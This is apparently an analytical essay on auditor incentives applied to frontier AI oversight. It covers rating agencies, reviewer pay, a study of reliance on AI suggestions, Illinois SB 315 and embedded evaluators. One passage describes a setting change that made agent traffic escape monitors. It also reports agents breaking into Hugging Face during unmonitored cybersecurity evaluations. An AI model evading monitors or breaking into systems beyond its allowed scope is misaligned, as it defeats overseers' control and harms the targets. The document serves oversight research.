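An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is safe to release. A second team could still check some findings, such as the share of agent traffic that a monitor reads or the monitor's catch rate on a fixed set of attacks. The developer would have to preserve the version of the system that the first team tested, because its systems may change within days.

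### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its business-oriented ratings team, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

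Each study compares judgements of the same debt or the same companies, so differences between clients can't explain the results, though neither study is a randomised trial.

Letting clients choose their rating agency can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an independent error of about one grade, and the borrower sees their preliminary opinions and buys the most favourable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the published rating will be about 0.85 grades too high on average. An AI developer that got preliminary opinions from three auditors before hiring one could gain the same advantage.

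American reforms mostly left this freedom in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. The fee then depends less on the rating, but the borrower can still go to another agency next time. Other rules restricted what else auditors and rating agencies could sell their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, argued unsuccessfully for making companies change auditors regularly. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

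### Paying individual reviewers

How a person is paid to review AI output affects how closely she reads it, even though she usually can't lose a client over one harsh verdict. Suppose she needs six minutes to review a code change properly or one minute to skim it. If her wage is hourly, she earns 20 an hour either way, so her pay gives her no reason to rush or to concentrate.

If the company pays her 2 per change instead, careful work still earns 20 an hour, but skimming earns 120. To remove this advantage, the company would have to take back an average of 1.67 for every change she skims. If it rechecks 10% of her work, and she makes an error in a fifth of the changes she skims, it has to deduct at least 83 for each error it finds, which is more than she earns in four hours of careful work. Few people would accept such a contract, so pay per item best suits work that the company can recheck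 cheaply and often.

A company could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other or with the AI, but this would penalise a reviewer who notices a subtle fault that the others or the AI missed.

A bonus for correct verdicts avoids this problem but doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) cites research on online workers which found that performance pay raised quality only on tasks where extra effort helps.

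### A bonus for not simply accepting the AI's answer

Holstein and colleagues also studied why people accept AI suggestions that they could have improved on. In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting is the better choice when

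P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a reviewer earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of answering independently at 1 penny. A reviewer who would be right 80% of the time then does best by accepting any AI suggestion that is at least 63% likely to be right. The extra accuracy from answering independently isn't worth the effort, so accepting is rational and doesn't mean the reviewer trusts the AI too much. A bonus of λ / P_H for each correct independent answer, where λ is the value of the effort and P_H is the reviewer's accuracy, raises the threshold to 80%. Here the bonus is 1.25 pence.

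To test such bonuses, the researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and how confident it was, then chose to accept it or solve the image themselves. The researchers randomly split them into three groups of 60:

- *Standard pay* was 6 pence for each correct answer.
- *The flat bonus* scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 more if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
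- *The targeted bonus* scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and 6 more for solving, but offered the extra money only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Answered correctly | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
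| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, by 1.59 standard deviations for the flat bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. Some of this independence was fake, since several participants admitted that they clicked "solve" to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. But people who solve an image correctly will also match the AI whenever it is right, so some matching answers came from participants who did the work.

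The exact size of the fall in reliance is uncertain because the averages give more weight to participants whose behaviour varied least. The 13.0% average for the flat bonus is lower than the rate for any of the three image types that Holstein and colleagues report separately. Weighting those three types equally gives reliance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%. The fall is still clear but smaller, particularly for the targeted bonus.

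The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people usually do better than the AI. Overall, it raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant, but with 60 people per group, an effect that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Their weighted tests seem to overstate the precision. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave about 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 under standard pay.

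A company could pay its engineers a targeted bonus for carefully reviewing changes that its monitor rated with low confidence. This would direct their effort well if the monitor's confidence were reliable. But a monitor that misses sabotage may still report high confidence, and then the engineer would get no bonus for looking. The company should therefore also offer the bonus on a random sample of the changes that the monitor passed with high confidence.

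### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor but lets them choose which one. The requirement is in the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the corresponding laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) have no such requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification.

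The Act requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also explain that the developer must retain the auditor. In practice, the developer selects and pays the auditor. The Act's wording doesn't require the developer to keep the same auditor from year to year, so it could replace a strict one. This arrangement is very close to the one Gujarat abandoned.

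The audit also covers compliance with the Act, which isn't the same as safety. The Act requires a developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If the framework is weak, an honest auditor could still find that the developer complied with it.

The Act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Publication should help outsiders notice an auditor that never reports a problem, but it will also help developers who want such an auditor to find one. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so there is still time to change how developers select auditors.

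### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An auditor who sees only documents and finished models can miss a great deal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records, usually in its own offices. They recommend starting with three areas:

- *Monitoring of internal agents.* Evaluators could check whether monitors cover all the important activity, whether they catch harmful actions, and whether their flags reach a reviewer in time.
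- *Security controls and permissions.* They could test whether agents can escape their restricted environments or obtain passwords and computing power that their tasks don't require.
- *Alignment.* They could examine versions of a model saved during training, because worrying behaviour may be visible halfway through and hidden by the end. They could also test a random sample of training tasks for flaws that reward cheating.

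METR's three weeks at Anthropic show why this access matters. Its evaluator found that changing one setting in an agent's computing environment could make the agent's traffic appear to come from a different tool, so the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who checked only the published percentage would not have found that gap.

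In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices, where they had planned to spend two days but needed six. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage. A small evaluator may struggle to raise that much, and if the developer pays for the usage, the evaluator depends on the developer even if it charges no fee.

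Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. If the developer refuses a request, it should explain why. They also identify several threats to the evaluators' independence:

- An evaluator may soften its findings because it hopes for more work or has become friendly with the staff. Rotation helps, as does having colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings.
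- Individual evaluators may want a job at the company. A waiting period before they can take one reduces this temptation, but makes recruitment harder in a small field. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.
- The developer may restrict access, control the evaluators' notes or block the report. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access in advance and letting evaluators keep editorial control, with narrow exceptions for sensitive information. At OpenAI, the company could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.
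- Fear of a lawsuit may discourage criticism. The contract can protect evaluators who test in good faith and stay within the agreed scope.

Charnock and colleagues also say that evaluators should avoid payments that depend on the outcome. The rule needs to cover contract renewals too. If a developer pays a fixed fee each year but can replace an evaluator that embarrasses it, the evaluator's future income depends on its findings even though no single payment does.

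After these two assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. Standing access would be a major improvement on occasional visits, which a developer can arrange when it expects good results. But these promises are voluntary, so the developers can withdraw them, and evaluators who know this may hesitate to publish their most damaging findings.

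### Who should pay the evaluator

Letting developers hire their own evaluators has practical advantages. Developers control the systems and can use a contract to protect their secrets. They may also know which specialists are best qualified, and they can hire them quickly.

The argument from access is the weakest, because inspectors can get inside a company without being hired by it. The United States stations at least two resident government inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and its bank examiners keep a permanent presence at the largest banks.

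Expertise is a more serious concern because few organisations can do this work, but a central fund could hire the same people at the same rates. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the trial needed, probably in part because the fees were good.

Speed matters when models change every few weeks, so an evaluator should be in place before anything goes wrong. The need for speed doesn't justify letting the developer choose the evaluator. An evaluator with an existing contract and working accounts could start investigating an incident the same day.

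Rotating auditors would probably achieve little by itself. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. An auditor that has to leave one client still benefits from a reputation for leniency when it looks for the next. Rotation is much more useful if someone other than the client picks the next auditor.

*Liability* also does little to deter bad audits if auditors' work is rarely checked. Gujarat could already strip auditors of their certification for inaccurate reports, but the threat had little effect when hardly anyone repeated their measurements. Legal risk can also discourage evaluators from criticising developers who might sue them. A sensible law would protect good-faith criticism and penalise auditors who certify a system without running the tests they claim to have run.

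*Public funding* removes the developer's direct control over the evaluator's income. But government inspectors need checking too. Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. A government that wants its domestic AI companies to succeed might also not want to hear bad news about them.

*Pooled fees* are closest to what worked in Gujarat. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into a fund, and an independent body would assign the evaluators and recheck some of their work. Suppose an evaluator earns 1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract immediately, reporting honestly costs it 2 million on average. The independent body can remove this cost by ignoring the verdict when it assigns future work.

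Sharing the cost of evaluators and assigning them at random would be difficult in frontier AI mainly because there are so few companies. If four developers split the cost equally and contributions are voluntary, any one of them can remove a quarter of the budget by leaving. Contributions would therefore have to be compulsory, and the body that assigns evaluators couldn't answer to the developers. If only three evaluators were qualified, random assignment would give a developer its preferred one a third of the time. Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment with 233 plants and dozens of audit firms, so their trial can't show how well it would work with only a few developers and evaluators.
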